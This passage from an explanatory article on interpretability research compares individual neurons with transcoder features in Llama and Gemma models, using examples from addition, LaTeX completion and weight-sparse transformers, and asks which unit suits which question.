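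Among the addition neurons, neuron 10677 separates sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, but its automatic label describes the word "and" in lists. Either the label is wrong or the neuron has more than one use. Neuron 8034 of layer 24 contributes when the tens digit of the sum is 6, and its label mentions the US president Lyndon B. Johnson. The label and the digit may be related, since Johnson was president in the 1960s.

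These circuits also contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels. The resulting diagram is much easier to read than the full circuit, but they chose its neurons for being easy to interpret.

### A group of neurons that completes LaTeX commands

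*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* looked for groups of neurons without first choosing a task. Its researchers, mostly at Goodfire, estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B mattered most on 10 million prompts and grouped those that often mattered together. They then tested the groups on another 10 million prompts.

A group of neurons passes on a given prompt if it is both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary if setting it to zero changes the predictions a lot, and sufficient if the predictions change little when the researchers zero the other neurons in the same layers (apart from a few that are nearly always important). If the model was certain of the next token, their thresholds require that zeroing the group cuts the token's probability to about 50% or less and that zeroing the other neurons leaves it at about 82% or more.

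One group of 11 neurons in ten layers completes LaTeX commands. In the study's example, the text ends with `\bar{y}_1 - \` and the model predicts "bar" with near certainty. Without the group, it predicts another backslash with a probability of 94%. This is the clearest causal evidence so far that neurons have a role in writing LaTeX. However, the evidence is for a group rather than a single neuron, and continuing a command after a backslash is a narrower role than recognising equations. The example also contains an earlier `\bar`, so some of the neurons may help to copy it.

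The arithmetic groups also work outside plain sums. After "43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model predicts "three", but setting eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 to zero changes the prediction to "four". A group of 42 neurons plays a similar role in multiplication. But small groups explain only part of the model. Even when the researchers counted every prompt on which a group accounted for at least one layer's contribution, groups of up to 128 neurons covered only 10.3% of prompts.

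### Learned features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski followed up the work of Arora and colleagues by comparing neurons with features from 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a learned feature a neuron feature if both its input and output directions closely match those of one neuron. Neuron features are a minority of the features in each transcoder, but in the late layers they account for about half or more of all feature activations.

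The features that matched neurons were also the more reliable ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. At a width of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if positive and negative activations count separately. Making the transcoder much larger therefore added few features that a second run would also find. A feature that appears in only one run could still describe something real, but there is less reason to think so.

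For addition, the choice of unit hardly matters. In three transcoders, the only features with strong effects on the result matched the neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* identified in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as large a drop as zeroing the neurons caused in the earlier study.

Learned features did better than neurons on two-word phrases like the ones Gurnee and colleagues studied. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best neuron and the best learned feature and looked at the text that activated each most. In that text, the learned feature was firing on the right phrase 76% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. Yet the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988 as detectors of the phrases, so here again a high probing score is weak evidence of what a unit mainly responds to.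 Neurons and learned features were about equally easy to interpret at their highest activations, but neurons were harder to interpret at lower ones.

The comparison also depends on what researchers want to preserve. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in each layer and trained a single linear map to correct the output. This preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns may therefore help it copy the layer while having little effect on the model's behaviour.

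### Training a model that is easier to read

Developers can train a model whose own neurons are easier to interpret, instead of looking for better units in an ordinary model. OpenAI did this in 2025 with weight-sparse transformers. Training forces most of the weights in these models to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and a person can trace them, whereas each neuron in an ordinary MLP layer reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. Anyone can browse a released Python model through Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*.

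OpenAI's researchers report that, for a given size, making the weights sparser gives simpler circuits but a weaker model. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than in the Llama models. The approach also can't explain models that already exist, so finding a neuron with a clear role in a sparse model for Python code is little evidence about whether a neuron in Llama 3 8B has one.

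### Which unit suits which question

Neurons are the right unit for claims about particular neurons, such as the claim that neuron 12439 supports results between 150 and 180. They also suit comparisons between stages of training and experiments that remove or change part of the model. In these experiments, using neurons avoids reconstruction error that could confuse the result.

Learned features are more useful than neurons for finding a concept that no single neuron isolates. A LaTeX command split into several tokens is a good example, since it resembles the two-word phrases that single neurons isolated poorly. Neurons are a better starting point for arithmetic in late layers, because the learned features that matter there tend to match individual neurons.

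Researchers can also use neurons and learned features to check each other. A researcher could train two transcoders on layer 24 of Llama 3 8B with different seeds and look in both for a feature that matches neuron 12439. In Gemma 3 4B, matching features typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, on a subset of the same contexts. If both transcoders contained a match that fired only on subtractions with results from 150 to 180, comparing its activations with the neuron's would show what else the neuron responds to. If neither contained a match, the neuron might still have a role, but its label would need support from experiments on the neuron itself.
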